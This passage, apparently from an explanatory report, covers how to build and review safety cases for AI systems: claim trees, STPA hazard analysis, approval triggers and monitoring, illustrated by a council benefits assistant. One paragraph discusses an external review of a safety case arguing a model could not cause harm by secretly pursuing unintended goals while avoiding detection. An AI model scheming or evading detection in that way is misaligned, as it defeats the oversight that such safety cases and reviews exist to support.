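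| Legal | Residents see a summary before the assistant files | Product | False: the team removed the screen |
| Model testing | The assistant works as well with its memory on | Engineers | Unknown |
| Product | The legal notice protects residents from errors | Legal | False: it only tells them to check |

Three of the five assumptions depend on the missing summary screen. Seen together, they make a good case for restoring it.

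### One argument for the whole assistant

A safety case brings all this together. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns an AI-enabled replica of British airspace, lists the usual parts: a main claim, groups of narrower claims that support it, evidence for the narrower claims, and the assumptions and reasoning behind the argument. The main claim needs to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends that the claim identify the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions and acceptable risk.

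For the council, a shortened version could look like this.

```
CLAIM: Version 1.3, with memory and filing switched on, is
acceptably safe for renewing housing claims in this city.
It causes an error in fewer than 1 claim in 1,000.
│
├─ Only the resident can use the resident's record
│    Evidence:   login and access tests
│    Assumption: residents keep their passwords secret
│
├─ The assistant applies the benefit rules correctly
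│    Evidence:   97% on test questions
│    Assumption: the rules have not changed since the test
│
└─ The facts in each claim are true on the day of filing
     Evidence:   NONE YET
     Assumption: residents read the details they confirm
```

Anyone reviewing the case should ask whether the main claim could be false even if all the claims under it were true. For the council's original five findings, the answer would have been yes. The structure also reveals a problem with the model test. If the assistant gets 3% of claims wrong, as it did with the test questions, something else must catch about 29 of every 30 errors to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Someone must also set that limit. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that public bodies must decide how much variation they accept and who has to justify relying on the results.

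To fill the gap in the evidence, testers could invent households, describe them to the assistant, move its clock forward seven months and ask it to renew their claims. In some households, a partner would have moved in or a child would have left. Others would be unchanged, so that an assistant that refused every claim would fail the test. If 300 renewals for changed households produce no errors, the testers can be 95% confident that the error rate for them is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 renewals without an error. Software can run that many tests, but simulated residents may answer the confirmation question more carefully than real ones, so the council also needs a trial with people.

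### When the approval expires

An approval should apply only to the system that the reviewers examined. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo approves a particular combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use. Waymo's reviewers also consider where the cars will drive and how many there will be, so an expansion can require a new judgement even if the software stays the same.

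The council could write its own rules into the launch decision.

| Change or event | What the council does |
|---|---|
| New colours or a corrected spelling | Records the change |
| A longer time limit for the memory | Repeats the privacy review and the memory-and-filing test |
| A new version of the underlying model | Repeats the model tests and the memory-and-filing test |
| New benefit rules | Repeats the legal review and updates the test questions |
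| Removal of the confirmation screen or another safeguard | Reopens every review that relied on it |
| A new tool or type of claim | Updates the hazard analysis and the matrix, then reopens the affected reviews |
| Three claims with outdated facts in one month | Stops filing until the head of benefits approves a restart |

These rules depend on what a change affects, not on how much code it alters. A longer memory limit would therefore trigger a review even though only one number has changed.

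### Uses on AI systems since 2025

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), Foote, McClatchy and colleagues used STPA at Massachusetts General Hospital to analyse a highly automated system that helps staff revise a patient's radiotherapy plan during the treatment session. Earlier studies describe the product as AI-driven. The hospital had to use it with another company's record-keeping software, and the team knew of no published hazard analysis for that combination.

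They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. They judged that existing checks would catch 257 of the 496, might catch another 144, and would probably miss 95. The 95 are predictions, not faults that earlier reviews had missed. Many problems could arise when staff moved information between the two companies' systems. For example, a therapist might not know where to enter the instructions for positioning a patient. The hospital added training, a team meeting before each treatment and a review after it. Because it began treating patients during the study, it could not measure whether errors fell.

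Seven people met for an hour a month for a year, and each spent several hours working between meetings. If "several" means three, that comes to about 340 hours, or two months' work for one person. The Google engineers report a similar scale of effort, with each analysis taking weeks, and say they found hundreds of dangerous scenarios, though not all the systems they studied use AI. Theo Klein of Google Maps writes in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that an analysis at the design stage caught critical flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. These engineers are promoting the method, so they have less reason to describe analyses that found nothing.

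*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They found that the company's framework covered misuse by people and misaligned models, but not the two in combination. They also could not tell whether "the model" included long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

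The safety case assumed that a model would need great skill at avoiding detection to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The example is a persuasive objection to the general assumption, but it gives little evidence of how likely a model is to cause such an accident. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have unpublished documents that answer some of their questions. It is also unclear whether the company used this safety case to decide on a release or wrote it only as research.

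Waymo reviews the whole system as part of its release process, judging twelve criteria as a set, including cybersecurity, collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. The criterion on pedestrians and cyclists draws on notable events from all the others, so reviewers can connect problems that look minor separately. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number, and they don't publish the company's targets. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme over several months. Such an audit can show that the process follows good practice, but not that every release is safe.

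### Arguments that assume their conclusion

The Nimrod's safety case was largely paperwork, written by people who already believed the aircraft was safe. An Anthropic report from February 2026 had a milder version of this problem. In it, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the evidence inadequate. According to METR, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. A company that reaches the right answer this way cannot be sure that the same method will work for its next model.

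Vague limits make it easier for a safety argument to assume what it should prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many arguments claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. To claim that its assistant was no worse than paper forms, the council would need to know how often the forms were wrong.

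A good defence is to have somebody argue that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues did this by writing three "counter-cases" against the main parts of the safety argument. The council could ask an experienced benefits adviser from outside the project to spend two days doing the same. Smaller organisations may struggle to find such people. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organisations that adopt AI note-takers for a safety case and a monitoring plan, as well as the safety clinician and hazard log that the health service already required. But Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, warn that general practices and social care providers have to evaluate and monitor AI systems without expert support. Those organisations may have little choice but to accept the supplier's account.

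### Hazards that nobody imagined

An empty row can appear only after someone has thought of the hazard. STPA's questions help people think of more hazards, but the answers still depend on who takes part and what they agree to leave out. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to study doctors who work with diagnostic AI. They identified hazards that they think ordinary risk standards neglect, such as doctors relying too much on the AI or rejecting good advice from it. However, they excluded poor data and algorithm failures. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a hospital that relied on their analysis alone would still have reviewed only part of the system.

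The radiotherapy studies give some idea of how much analysts miss. Foote and colleagues report that no unsafe action outside their list occurred in more than 600 treatment sessions. But they kept revising the analysis during the first year of treatment, so the list partly reflected what they had learned from that experience. Another team analysed the same product by a different method before using it. After a year, it had found several failures it had not anticipated, and some of its original worries had turned out not to apply.

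AI models can suggest more hazards and do much of the drafting. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that people who use a language model for STPA usually leave that model out of the analysis. If the same model also summarised the design for the gates, the hazard analysis could miss the same hazards they do. The council therefore still needs its default owner for unlisted hazards and a way to notice them after launch.

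### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

Traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI agents strain all three assumptions, partly because AI tools may select or produce the evidence. Review time is another difficulty. If every weekly update needed four person-months of outside review, a company would need more than 17 full-time reviewers for one product.

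Staged release to a small share of users works well for frequent faults that appear quickly, but it would have done little for the council. Suppose 1% of residents used the assistant for two weeks before everyone else. At 40,000 claims a year, they would file about 15 claims in that time. Even if 1% of claims contained an error from the start, the chance of seeing one among those 15 would be only 14%. No fact the assistant remembered would be more than two weeks old, while the family's record took months to become false. The test with the clock moved forward is much better suited to this fault.

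Monitoring can continue for as long as the product is in use, provided that somebody responds to the results. Google's safety delay failed because nobody received the warning. Complaints would also be a poor warning at the council, since an overpaid family may not notice or may have little reason to report it. The council could instead phone a random sample of households each month and compare their circumstances with their claims. One named benefits officer, with a named deputy for absences, would receive the results and could stop filing the same day without permission from the five gates. The head of benefits would still own the risk.

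Scaling each review to the likely effect of the change, as the council's rules do, saves the most time. To catch small changes that add up, the council should compare each new version with the last one it reviewed in full, not with last week's. A full review once a year would catch some of what the rules miss. If it took as long as the hospital's analysis, it would take about two months of one person's time.
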